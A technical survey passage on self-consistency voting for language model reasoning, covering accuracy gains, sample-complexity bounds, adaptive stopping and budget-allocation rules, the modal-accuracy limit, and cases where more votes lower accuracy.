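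A reported gain from voting can include the effects of other changes. On MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, Minerva 540B answered 63.9% of questions correctly without voting and 75.0% with 16 votes. But Lewkowycz and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompts only when voting; without voting, they took the option the model scored highest. The 11.1-point difference therefore combines the effects of reasoning and voting.

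### Tests that are nearly solved

Better models have left much less room for improvement on older tests. In the single-author preprint *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) argues that voting has become wasteful on questions that models already answer reliably. Loo tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on MATH-500 and HotpotQA, comparing a single chain of thought with groups of 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was tested only on MATH-500, with groups of up to 15. A second model read the responses and chose the most consistent answer, which replaced a plain count of votes. Another model then graded that answer against the reference.

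On HotpotQA, which requires the model to combine facts from several documents, voting over 20 samples raised Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points and used about 20 times as many tokens. Loo tested this model on only 250 questions, so the gain amounts to one question. On MATH-500, Flash-Lite's accuracy rose up to about 10 samples, then levelled off and declined slightly beyond 15.

Pro scored 98.0% on MATH-500 with one sample, 99.2% with 3 and 99.6% with 15. Using 15 samples added 1.6 points for about 15 times the tokens, and three samples achieved three-quarters of that gain. Voting over 15 samples cut Pro's error rate by 80% (from ten errors to two, if it answered all 500 problems), a larger relative reduction than voting gave R1-Zero on AIME.

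Loo attributes Flash-Lite's decline to faulty chains of thought that enter the vote as the number of samples grows. The evidence for this is weak, because one or two questions could account for a slight drop on a test of 250, and either the model that chose the answers or the one that graded them could have caused it. A stronger argument against routine voting is the wasted computation, since nearly all of Pro's extra samples went to questions it already answered correctly. Loo acknowledges that both tests may now be too easy to show where voting remains useful, and recommends keeping it for problems a model can't reliably solve in one attempt.

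### Harder and newer contests

Voting has more room to improve accuracy on recent mathematics contests. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (May 2025) reports single-sample and voting scores for the 14B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, on tests including AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Contest | Average sample | 64 votes | Gain in points | Share of error removed |
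|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 72.4% | 80.6% | 8.2 | 30% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.9% | 67.0% | 13.1 | 28% |
| HMMT 2024 | 36.4% | 40.6% | 4.2 | 7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 36.5% | 50.1% | 13.6 | 21% |

The AIME 2024 scores are close to DeepSeek's own figures for this model, 69.7% and 80.0%. The model was almost equally accurate on the two HMMT contests before voting, but voting added over three times as many points on the 2025 one. Results on such short contests can differ by chance, but a model can also have the same average accuracy on two contests with different patterns of error. For example, if it solves a third of the problems every time and never solves the rest, voting adds nothing.

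In the preprint *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 questions from five contests, including AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. The models were an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time on average, so these questions were still far from solved for models of this size. This figure is a baseline for studying ways to correct the vote and does not measure how much accuracy voting added.

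Ma and Zhang's results also suggest that using a better model can improve accuracy more than adding votes. They took a majority vote over 16 samples from the 8B model, then replaced the winning answer if enough of eight samples from one of the stronger models agreed on a different one. At every agreement threshold they tried, this combination was less accurate than a vote over the stronger model's eight samples alone.

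## How fast does accuracy rise with more samples, and when can sampling stop?

The first few extra samples usually add the most accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested LaMDA-137B with 1, 5, 10, 20 and 40 samples on arithmetic and commonsense tests. Accuracy kept improving up to 40 samples, but in most cases the gains slowed early. They therefore suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples, which should give most of the improvement with much less computation.

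Their figures for the weaker UL2-20B show that the advice fits some tests better than others.

| Samples | AQuA | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 24.9% | 11.3% |
| 10 | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| 40 | 26.9% | 15.0% |

On AQuA, five samples gave 72% of the accuracy gain from 40 samples, and ten gave 78%. On MultiArith, the shares were only 33% and 51%. These percentages are rough, because the AQuA scores for 1 to 10 samples varied by about two points from run to run. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) found that the accuracy of a newer model, gpt-oss-20b, was also still rising between 10 and 100 samples on all four tests it plotted, including MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

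### The rate for one question

The number of samples a question needs depends mostly on its margin. Suppose the correct answer has probability p and a rival has a smaller probability q. The vote can fail if the rival gets at least as many votes as the correct answer.

To bound the chance of this, keep a score that starts at 1. Each vote for the rival multiplies the score by √(p/q), each vote for the correct answer divides it by the same factor, and any other vote leaves it unchanged. The factor is greater than 1, so the score is 1 or more exactly when the rival has tied or beaten the correct answer. On average, one sample multiplies the score by

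$$q\sqrt{\frac{p}{q}} + p\sqrt{\frac{q}{p}} + (1-p-q) = 1 - (\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$$

The samples are independent, so the average score after n of them is this number to the power n. The score is never negative, so the probability that it is 1 or more can't exceed its average. Since 1 − x is never greater than e⁻ˣ, it follows that

$$P(\text{rival ties or wins}) \le e^{-n(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2}$$

The bound shrinks by a constant factor with each sample, at a rate of (√p − √q)². The table shows how many samples bring the bound down to 1% when the correct answer has probability 0.40.

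| Rival's probability | Margin | Rate | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.1000 | about 46 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0343 | about 134 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0072 | about 641 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0017 | about 2,760 |

The model is right 40% of the time in every row, but the last question needs 60 times as many samples as the first. When p and q are close, the rate is roughly (p − q)² divided by 2(p + q), so halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of samples.

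The bound is somewhat conservative. A normal approximation suggests that about 30 samples would be enough in the first row and about 1,600 in the last. But the bound covers only one rival answer, and each additional rival adds a term. With six wrong answers at 0.10 each, the requirement rises from 46 samples to 64.

*Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Feng, Alonso and Odonnat, 2025) proves a similar bound for the whole vote. A mathematics question can have unlimited possible answers, so adding a term for each would make the bound useless. The proof instead groups the rare answers together, which leaves the same rate plus a correction that vanishes as the number of samples grows. If the modal answer is wrong, the formula describes how quickly the vote settles on it.

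They also compared the predicted rates with how fast voting errors actually fell for three open models on MMLU, MATH and GPQA-Diamond. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1.00 in the four combinations they highlight. Errors fell about 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as the formula predicts, which is consistent with a conservative bound.

### From one question to a whole benchmark

The error on a single question falls exponentially with the number of samples, but accuracy on a benchmark improves much more slowly because questions with close votes take many more samples to settle. After n samples, the unsettled questions are roughly those whose exponential rate is below 1/n. Since the rate grows with the square of the margin between the top two answers, these are the questions with margins below a threshold proportional to 1/√n. If margins near zero are spread evenly, the share of questions still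 unsettled is also proportional to 1/√n.

The same result follows from averaging the exponentials. Let f(m) be the density of questions with rate m, and consider only questions whose modal answer is correct. The average error is about

$$\text{error}(n) = \int_0^1 e^{-mn} f(m)\,dm$$

If the share of questions with a rate below m is proportional to √m, then f(m) is close to c/√m for small m, where c is a constant. Substituting u = mn gives

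$$\text{error}(n) \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \int_0^\infty \frac{e^{-u}}{\sqrt{u}}\,du = \frac{c\sqrt{\pi}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The remaining error, averaged over questions, follows a power law and halves when the number of samples quadruples. The decline is slow entirely because of questions with very small margins. If the error on every question fell at an exponential rate above some fixed positive value, the average would fall exponentially too.

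Feng and colleagues derive the 1/√n law by assuming that every possible pair of probabilities for the model's top two answers is equally likely. The law still holds if they give less weight to questions on which the model spreads its probability over many answers. If they instead give less weight to questions on which the top two answers are nearly equally likely, the error falls faster, for example as n to the power −3/2, but still follows a power law.

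On a real benchmark, the power law describes the gap between the accuracy with n samples and the accuracy that unlimited samples would reach, which is generally below 100%. Suppose this limit is 80% and one sample scores 60%. Under a 1/√n law, accuracy would be 70% with 4 samples, 75% with 16 and 77.5% with 64. Whatever the limit, five samples would give 66% of the improvement over one sample that 40 would give, and ten would give 81%. UL2-20B's shares on AQuA, 72% and 78%, are close to this, but its shares on MultiArith are much lower. The law holds when n is large, so it is only a rough guide for so few samples.

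Feng and colleagues tested the prediction with Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and Qwen2.5-32B on GPQA-Diamond, at temperatures from 0.4 to 1. Errors closely followed a power law on questions whose modal answer was correct, but the pattern was weaker where the modal answer was wrong. Across all questions, accuracy on free-response tests such as GSM8K still approached its limit along a power law, while accuracy on multiple-choice tests often rose and then fell.

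### Stopping when the leader is probably ahead

Taking the same number of samples for every question is wasteful if some need 46 and others 2,760. The probabilities of the answers aren't known in advance, but the votes give some indication of them, and a stopping rule uses the votes to decide after each sample whether to take another. These rules find the modal answer with fewer samples but don't make it more likely to be correct.

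Aggarwal and colleagues introduced one of the first such rules, Adaptive-Consistency, in 2023. As Feng and colleagues describe it, the rule works as follows:

1. Draw a sample and update the vote counts.
2. Take the two answers with the most votes, and calculate the probability that the leader is really the less likely of the two. The calculation assumes that, before any votes, every split of probability between them was equally plausible.
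3. Stop and return the leader if this probability is below a chosen threshold, or if the number of samples has reached a maximum. Otherwise, draw again.

If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the probability in the second step is the area below one half under a beta distribution with parameters n₁ + 1 and n₂ + 1.

| Votes | Chance that the leader is really behind |
|---|---|
| 3–0 | 6.3% |
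| 4–0 | 3.1% |
| 4–1 | 10.9% |
| 5–1 | 6.3% |
| 6–1 | 3.5% |

With a threshold of 5%, the rule stops after four unanimous votes, but if one vote goes to another answer, it needs at least seven votes in total. Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, from 2024, is a simpler method that draws samples in small groups and stops when every sample in a group gives the same answer.

Rules that stop this early sometimes choose an answer that isn't the most likely one. If the two most likely answers have probabilities 0.40 and 0.35, there is a 1.5% chance (0.35⁴) that the first four samples all give the second answer, in which case Adaptive-Consistency stops there. Feng and colleagues found that Adaptive-Consistency was very efficient with few samples but often stopped improving when allowed more.

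They also studied PPR-1v1, a stricter rule from earlier work in statistics. It limits the chance of returning anything but the modal answer, even though it checks the votes after every sample. It requires the height of the beta distribution at one half, rather than the area below one half, to be less than the allowed error divided by the number of rivals. With one rival and an allowed error of 5%, PPR-1v1 needs eight unanimous votes where Adaptive-Consistency needs four. As the allowed error approaches zero, no rule with the same guarantee needs fewer samples on average, but PPR-1v1 is inefficient when samples are few.

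Komiyama and colleagues developed a rule that considers all the answers seen so far, not just the top two, and leaves room for answers that haven't appeared yet. They call the result of infinitely many votes "best-of-∞", although the method is a majority vote and involves no verifier. After each sample, their program draws 1,000 sets of answer probabilities that are plausible given the votes. It then finds the fraction P of these sets in which the current leader is the most likely answer. If s different answers have appeared, it calculates

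$$\text{Bayes factor} \approx s \times \frac{P}{1-P}$$

This number measures how strongly the votes support the leader. Sampling stops when the number reaches a chosen threshold or after 100 samples. With a 4–1 vote, for example, P is about 0.89 and the Bayes factor is about 16. Komiyama and colleagues prove that, as the threshold and the maximum number of samples grow, the selected answer converges to the one an infinite vote would select, provided no two answers tie for the highest probability.

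With gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the stopping rule matched the accuracy of a fixed 10 samples per question using an average of 3, and matched a fixed 100 using an average of about 10. Token use fell by a smaller proportion than the number of samples, because the rule tends to stop early on easy questions, where responses are often short.

### Learning more from each sample

The stopping rules above record only the final answer from each sample. On a multiple-choice question, the model calculates a probability for every option before it chooses one, and these probabilities provide more information from the same chain of thought. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a September preprint, gives an example in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct finished its reasoning with probabilities of 0.26, 0.43, 0.21 and 0.10 for options A to D. An ordinary vote records a single letter,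 which could be A even though B is more probable. The paper's method, ASC-D, records all four probabilities and stops sampling once the accumulated differences favor one option strongly enough over every other.

How much the probabilities help depends on how they vary from one chain to the next. Suppose the two most likely answers have overall probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30. According to the researchers' large-sample formula, the best possible rule that uses only the final answers needs about 640 samples on average for a 1% error. If every chain ended with the same probabilities, a rule that used them would need about 48. But if every chain ended with complete certainty in one option, the probabilities would add nothing to the vote. In the best case, halving the margin between the top two answers doubles the number of samples needed instead of quadrupling it.

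Huang and colleagues tested ASC-D on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and report that it used 46.4% to 95.6% fewer samples than stopping rules based only on the answers. The reduction was largest on questions with small margins. The method needs a known list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities, so it doesn't directly suit open-ended mathematics questions or services that return only text.

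### Sharing a budget across questions

Someone with a thousand questions and a fixed amount of computation also has to decide which questions deserve more samples. If the rates were known, the best division would follow from a short calculation. On a question with rate m that has had x samples, the expected error is about e⁻ᵐˣ, so a little more sampling reduces it by m e⁻ᵐˣ per sample. The total error is lowest when this benefit is the same for every question that receives samples. Setting it equal to some value λ gives

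$$x = \frac{\ln(m/\lambda)}{m}$$

for questions with m above λ, and no samples for the rest. Take λ = 0.01 and a correct answer with probability 0.40. A question with a rival at 0.10 gets 23 samples, and one with a rival at 0.20 gets 36. A question with a rival at 0.30 or 0.35 gets none, because the same samples do more good elsewhere. Feng and colleagues show that this division can improve the benchmark power law from 1/√n to about 1/n, where n is the average number of samples per question.

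Since the rates aren't known in practice, they developed Blend-ASC, which estimates the state of each contest as the votes arrive. It keeps a vote count for every question and ranks the questions from least to most settled in two ways, once by Adaptive-Consistency's measure and once by PPR-1v1's. At step t of a total budget of T samples, it draws the next sample for the question with the lowest value of

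$$\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)R_1 + \frac{t}{T}R_2$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the question's positions in the two rankings. Adaptive-Consistency's ranking therefore dominates at the start, when it works best, and PPR-1v1's dominates at the end. A question that has already received more than 16 times the average number of samples gets no more, which prevents a few near-ties from using up the budget.

The table shows the average number of samples per question that each method needed to match an ordinary majority vote over 64 or 128 samples at a temperature of 0.8. For this comparison, Feng and colleagues modified Adaptive-Consistency so that it also shared a fixed budget across questions.

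| Model and test | Adaptive, to match 64 | Blend-ASC, to match 64 | Adaptive, to match 128 | Blend-ASC, to match 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | 13 | 11 | 128 | 22 |
| Qwen-Math, GSM8K | 6 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | 16 | 14 | 77 | 31 |
| Qwen-Math, MATH | 7 | 7 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama-3B, GPQA-Diamond | 33 | 26 | 102 | 80 |
| Qwen-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 13 | 8 | 29 | 25 |

On average, Blend-ASC used 6.8 times fewer samples than an ordinary 64-sample vote, compared with 5.9 times fewer for Adaptive-Consistency. Most of the saving therefore comes from adapting to the votes, which both methods do, and Blend-ASC's advantage is clearest at the larger budget. Blend-ASC also beat a method that used the true answer probabilities to divide samples among questions in advance, which used 4.7 times fewer samples than the ordinary vote. A fixed division can't adjust when an answer takes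 a lucky early lead or the count is unexpectedly close.

The saving depends on the temperature. At 1.0, Blend-ASC used 3.1 times fewer samples than a 64-sample vote and 4.0 times fewer than a 128-sample vote. Feng and colleagues also included only questions whose most common answer was correct, and they simulated the votes by drawing from 100 stored samples per question. In real use, some samples would go to questions where the vote converges on a wrong answer, so the saving could differ. According to the ICML 2026 summary of *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Blend-ASC has the practical advantage that it needs no tuning and fits any sample budget.

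*PETS* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also divides a budget between questions, and it adds a version for questions that arrive one at a time. This version first draws four samples. If all four agree, the question is probably easy, while a 2–1–1 split suggests a harder one. It uses this pattern to sort the question into a difficulty group, then assigns it a number of samples calculated from training questions. When all the questions are available at the start, PETS instead draws each new sample where the expected improvement is greatest.

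Liu and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed to reproduce the result of a 64-sample vote on every question. For Qwen3-4B on GPQA-Diamond, PETS needed 2,780 samples, or about 14 per question, when all the questions were available in advance. Giving every question the same number of samples took 11,013, or about 56 each. The version of PETS for questions arriving one at a time saved up to 55% on the same test, but it sometimes did worse than equal division on short mathematics contests. On HMMT, for example, QwenLong-L1.5-30B needed 872 samples with PETS and 803 with equal division.

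These large savings in samples had little effect on accuracy. With 2,780 samples divided equally, Qwen3-4B already matched the 64-sample vote on 96% of the GPQA-Diamond questions and scored 68.9%, while PETS scored 69.7%.

### Stopping when the result can't change

The rules described so far can all return a different answer from the full vote. Li and Li, in their October 2026 preprint, describe a rule that always returns the same answer. It stops sampling as soon as the remaining votes can't change the winner, even if they all go to the same rival.

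Suppose the budget for the egg problem is seven samples, and they arrive in the order shown here.

| Sample | Answer | Votes for 18 | Votes for 26 | Samples left | Most votes 26 could reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 26 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After four samples, 26 could still win by 4 votes to 3. After five, 18 has 4 votes, while 26 can reach only 3 and an answer that hasn't appeared yet can reach only 2. The last two samples are unnecessary because 18 is certain to win.

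Adaptive-Consistency would keep sampling here, because with votes of 4–1 there is still a 10.9% chance that 26 is the model's more likely answer. It estimates which answer would win with unlimited votes, whereas the exact rule only has to give the same result as seven votes.

The exact rule stops sampling when the leading answer is ahead of every rival by more than the number of samples left. A lead equal to that number is enough if the leader would win a tie. When the list of possible answers isn't known, the leader's own total must also exceed the number of samples left, in case they all give the same new answer. This extra check delays stopping by at most one sample. The rule works even if the samples aren't independent or some of them are abstentions.

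A rule that always reproduces the result of the full vote can stop only when no sequence of remaining votes could change the winner. Such a rule can skip at most half of the planned samples, because before the halfway point even an answer that has received every vote has fewer votes than there are samples left.

The typical saving depends on the margin, written here as g. After N of B samples, the leader is ahead by about gN votes, and the rule stops when this lead equals the B − N samples left. Solving for N gives

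$$N \approx \frac{B}{1+g}, \qquad \text{share of samples saved} \approx \frac{g}{1+g}$$

When the maximum number of samples is large, the exact rule saves about 23% of them at a margin of 0.30 but less than 5% at a margin of 0.05. It therefore helps least on close questions, which need the most samples.

Li and Li tested the rule on stored sets of 16 responses from five small open models. It saved 28.35% of the samples on MMLU-Pro and 30.26% on GSM-Symbolic, a set of variations on GSM8K problems, without changing any final answer. When margins were wide, savings came closer to the 50% limit with larger budgets. With 1,024 samples on GSM8K, the rule saved 39.6% for Llama-3-8B and 47.1% for Llama-3-70B. On the harder MATH problems, where margins were smaller, savings levelled off at 15.8% and 26.3%, respectively.

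In Li and Li's tests, stopping rules that allow some risk saved more samples than the exact rule, but they changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 answers.

Using fewer samples doesn't always shorten the wait. A stopping rule can't be applied until some answers have arrived, whereas all 16 samples for an ordinary vote can be requested at once. When Li and Li ran the models one request at a time on MMLU-Pro, the exact rule cut the total time by 26.2% to 36.6%. In a separate test with four requests at a time, it cut the time by 9.6% to 21.6%. Running all 16 in parallel was faster still.

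## Why does accuracy level off, and when does it fall?

Drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to return the model's modal answer, the one it is most likely to give. This raises accuracy on questions where the modal answer is correct and lowers it on the rest, where the correct answer can win by chance when there are few votes. Accuracy on a benchmark levels off once extra samples no longer change the winning answer on nearly every question. It can fall before then if the winning answer takes longer to stabilize on questions where the modal answer is wrong.

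### The limit of voting accuracy

Suppose the modal answer to a question has probability 0.40 and the next most likely answer has 0.30. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability as samples accumulate. Eventually every share stays less than 0.05 from its probability, so the modal answer has more than 35% of the votes, every other answer has less, and the modal answer wins. The same argument works for any gap between the top two probabilities, with half the gap in place of 0.05, but a small gap takes far more samples.

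The same holds when a question has unlimited possible answers, because all but a few of them together have a probability below 0.30, and none of these can get more votes than the whole group.

The vote's accuracy on a question therefore tends to 100% if the modal answer is correct and to 0% if it is wrong. Averaging over the questions gives

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \text{accuracy}(n) = \frac{\text{questions whose modal answer is correct}}{\text{all questions}}$$

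The right-hand side is the model's modal accuracy on the benchmark. Bay and Yearick, who prove this result, call this accuracy the "modal ceiling". The one exception is an exact tie for first place. If the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer tie as the most likely, the vote never settles on either and is correct half of the time.

A made-up benchmark of five questions shows how this limit relates to single-sample accuracy and to coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct sample.

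| Question | Probability of the correct answer | Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | Accuracy with unlimited votes | Coverage with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| D | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0% | 100% |
| E | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 0.43 | | 60% | 80% |

With enough samples, voting raises accuracy by 17 points, from 43% to 60%. The model is equally accurate on C and D with one sample, but voting raises accuracy by 70 points on C and lowers it by 30 on D. In general, the long-run gain from voting is modal accuracy minus single-sample accuracy, which can be zero or negative.

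Coverage behaves differently because an extra sample can't remove a correct answer that has already appeared. If the correct answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

On question D, coverage is 97% with ten samples, while the vote's accuracy is falling toward zero. Even an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, though it has almost no chance of winning the vote. Coverage keeps rising until it includes every question the model has any chance of getting right.

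### Ten thousand samples per problem

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew 10,000 independent samples per problem, an unusually large number, from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct on 128 random problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. To choose a single answer, they tried majority voting and reward models, a kind of verifier.

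On 128 MATH problems, the 8B model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, while the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, at least one answer was correct for 126 problems, but that method chose a correct answer for only 53. Extra coverage is much more useful when a program can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, which uses tests to check repairs to real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250.

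Brown and colleagues released their samples, which let others check whether voting levels off at modal accuracy. Li and Li reanalysed the MATH samples after normalising the answers.

| Model | Samples | Coverage | Voting accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 66.4% | 38.8% | 27.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,024 | 91.6% | 43.2% | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 16 | 80.0% | 58.6% | 21.4 |
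| Llama-3-70B | 1,024 | 95.2% | 60.4% | 34.8 |

Li and Li then found the most common answer to each problem among all 10,000 samples. It was correct on 43.0% of the problems for the 8B model and 60.2% for the 70B model, almost exactly the voting accuracy with 1,024 samples. The agreement is slightly less impressive because the 10,000 samples include the ones used for the votes. Voting accuracy can be slightly higher than the accuracy of the most common answer, as it is here, because with a limited number of samples the correct answer wins some close votes that it would lose with unlimited samples.

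The timing of correct answers helps explain why higher coverage improved the vote so little. If a correct answer first appears more than halfway through 1,024 samples, the model probably gives it less than once in 500 attempts. Li and Li found that on MATH, with a budget of 256 samples or more, no correct answer that first appeared in the second half of the samples won the vote. With 16 samples, where a late first appearance is weaker evidence that an answer is rare, 8% of these answers won for the 8B model and 10% for the 70B model.

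Many other correct answers led the vote at some point and then lost. With 16 samples, this happened in 38% of the 70B model's failures where the correct answer had appeared. A lead after the first sample counts, so some of these leads were brief.

Bay and Yearick found a large gap between coverage and the vote's accuracy on MATH-500 for the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, sampled at a temperature of 0.8. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Coverage reached 88% with 256 samples, while the vote levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. A strict majority rule would have levelled off at only 20%, the share of problems that the model answers correctly more than half of the time.

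The gap between coverage and voting accuracy is smaller on easier tests. Bay and Yearick found that, in Brown and colleagues' GSM8K samples, coverage rounded to 100% for both models, while voting accuracy levelled off at 87% for the 8B model and 97% for the 70B model.

Bay and Yearick describe the gap as the problems a model can solve without being able to pick out its solution. This probably overstates what the models can solve, because coverage counts any sample with the right final answer, whatever the reasoning. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a very small model with a single-sample accuracy of 0.27% on MATH, reached a coverage of 57% with 10,000 samples. Such a model probably cannot solve more than half of a set of competition problems. An answer such as 2 or 12 can easily turn up by chance in 10,000 attempts.

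They also suggest sampling a number of votes on the order of the "effective number of answers", which measures how widely a model spreads its probability across answers. For the 1B model, the median was about 13, so its answers to a typical problem were about as concentrated as an even choice among 13. But the effective number is a poor guide to when the vote will settle. A question with two answers at 0.51 and 0.49 has an effective number of only 2, but the margin is so small that it takes more than 10,000 votes to be 99% sure of the winner.

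### Rising and then falling

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) found in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* that voting accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows. They attribute this to benchmarks that mix easy questions, where the model's most likely answer is correct, with hard ones, where it is wrong.

On a benchmark with two possible answers per question, a model might be right with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.4 on the other half.

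| Votes | Easy half | Hard half | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 66.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 65.4% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 26.7% | 63.3% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 7.4% | 53.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Accuracy peaks at three votes. It then falls below the accuracy of a single sample and keeps falling towards a modal accuracy of 50%. So "modal ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a vote over a few samples can be more accurate than this limit.

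The peak comes early because the easy half settles faster. To see why, start with an odd number of votes, 2m − 1, and add two more. The result can change only if the first votes split m to m − 1 and both new votes go to the side that is behind. When the correct answer is behind, this happens with probability

$$\binom{2m-1}{m}p^{m+1}(1-p)^m$$

and when it is ahead, with probability

$$\binom{2m-1}{m}p^m(1-p)^{m+1}$$

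The first case adds a correct result and the second removes one, so the change in accuracy is the difference between them:

$$\binom{2m-1}{m}p^m(1-p)^m(2p-1)$$

For m = 1, this is the gain for three jurors calculated earlier, and the last factor again determines its sign. The product p(1 − p) controls how fast the changes shrink as votes are added. It is 0.09 on the easy half and 0.24 on the hard half, so the gains shrink faster than the losses. Going from one vote to three raises accuracy by 7.2 points on the easy half and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard half. Going from three to five raises it by only 1.9 points on the easy half and lowers it by 3.5 on the hard half.

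Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of votes on a benchmark of this kind. Here it gives about 2.8, which rounds to three. The best number is larger when more of the questions are easy. If 80% of the questions had a success rate of 0.9 and the rest 0.4, accuracy would rise from 80% with one vote to a peak of 85.7% with five, then decline back to 80% as more votes were added.

Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise. Suppose the success rate is 0.6 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half. Accuracy on the hard half approaches its limit of zero before accuracy on the easier half gets close to 100%. Overall accuracy falls from 35.0% with one vote to 33.8% with three, recovers to 35.6% with seven, and eventually approaches 50%. Someone who tried only three or five votes would wrongly conclude that voting reduces accuracy on this benchmark.

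Chen and colleagues tested these ideas with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on four sets of multiple-choice questions, averaging over 1,000 runs. Their main case study used AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims that the model had to label as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence or lacking enough evidence. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes grew from 2 to 1,000. On one claim, the model gave the correct label 34% of the time and a particular wrong label 56% of the time, so a large vote almost always picked the wrong label.

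A curve fitted to the accuracy on AVeriTeC with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 votes closely predicted the accuracy at other numbers of votes. In principle, a user could use such a curve to find the best number of votes from a small trial, but the trial needs questions with known answers. The evidence that this method finds exactly the right number comes from artificial benchmarks with two levels of difficulty, designed to fit the theory's assumptions.

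### Losses on most questions, gains on average

A benchmark average can hide how many questions voting makes worse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* counts these questions across all of GPQA-Diamond for two small models without long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna drew about 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7, and says that voting "backfires" on a question if the expected accuracy of a vote over 64 samples is lower than the average accuracy of one sample.

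| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions for both models, but it raised both averages because the gains were larger than the losses. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on each of 60 questions where its most common answer is wrong, and 55% of the time on each of 40 questions where its most common answer is right. Unlimited voting lowers accuracy by 20 points on each of the 60 questions and raises it by 45 points on each of the 40, so average accuracy rises from 34% to 40%.

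With four options, the possible gains are also larger than the possible losses. A vote can't lose more than 50 points, because the correct answer has a probability below one half whenever the modal answer is wrong. It can gain up to 75, because a correct modal answer can have a probability just above one quarter. The largest changes Bahuguna found are close to these limits.

The high rate of backfiring makes voting look more harmful than it is. It counts any decline, so a question on which accuracy falls from 2% to 0% counts as much as one on which it falls by 47 points. It also has a high baseline for weak models. If a model guessed at random but slightly favored one arbitrary option on each question, that option would be correct about a quarter of the time, so voting would backfire on about three-quarters of the questions without changing average accuracy. Llama-3-8B was only 2.3 points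 above chance, so its rate of 65.7% is unsurprising. Bahuguna acknowledges that Qwen2.5-7B is better evidence.

The finding held up well within this benchmark. Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and publicly recorded a prediction that voting would backfire on at least a third of the other 151. It backfired on 60.3% of them for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. Qwen's average accuracy on these questions was 31.8% both with and without voting, so the average gain in the table may not be reliable.

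If every question counts equally, average accuracy is enough to choose between always voting and never voting, but losses on individual questions matter when the choice can be made separately for each one. Bahuguna used the answer key to choose the best number of votes for each question from seven options between 1 and 64. This raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, about 14 and 17 points above a single sample. Some of that gain came from choosing and scoring with the same samples, and Bahuguna estimates the real potential gain at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

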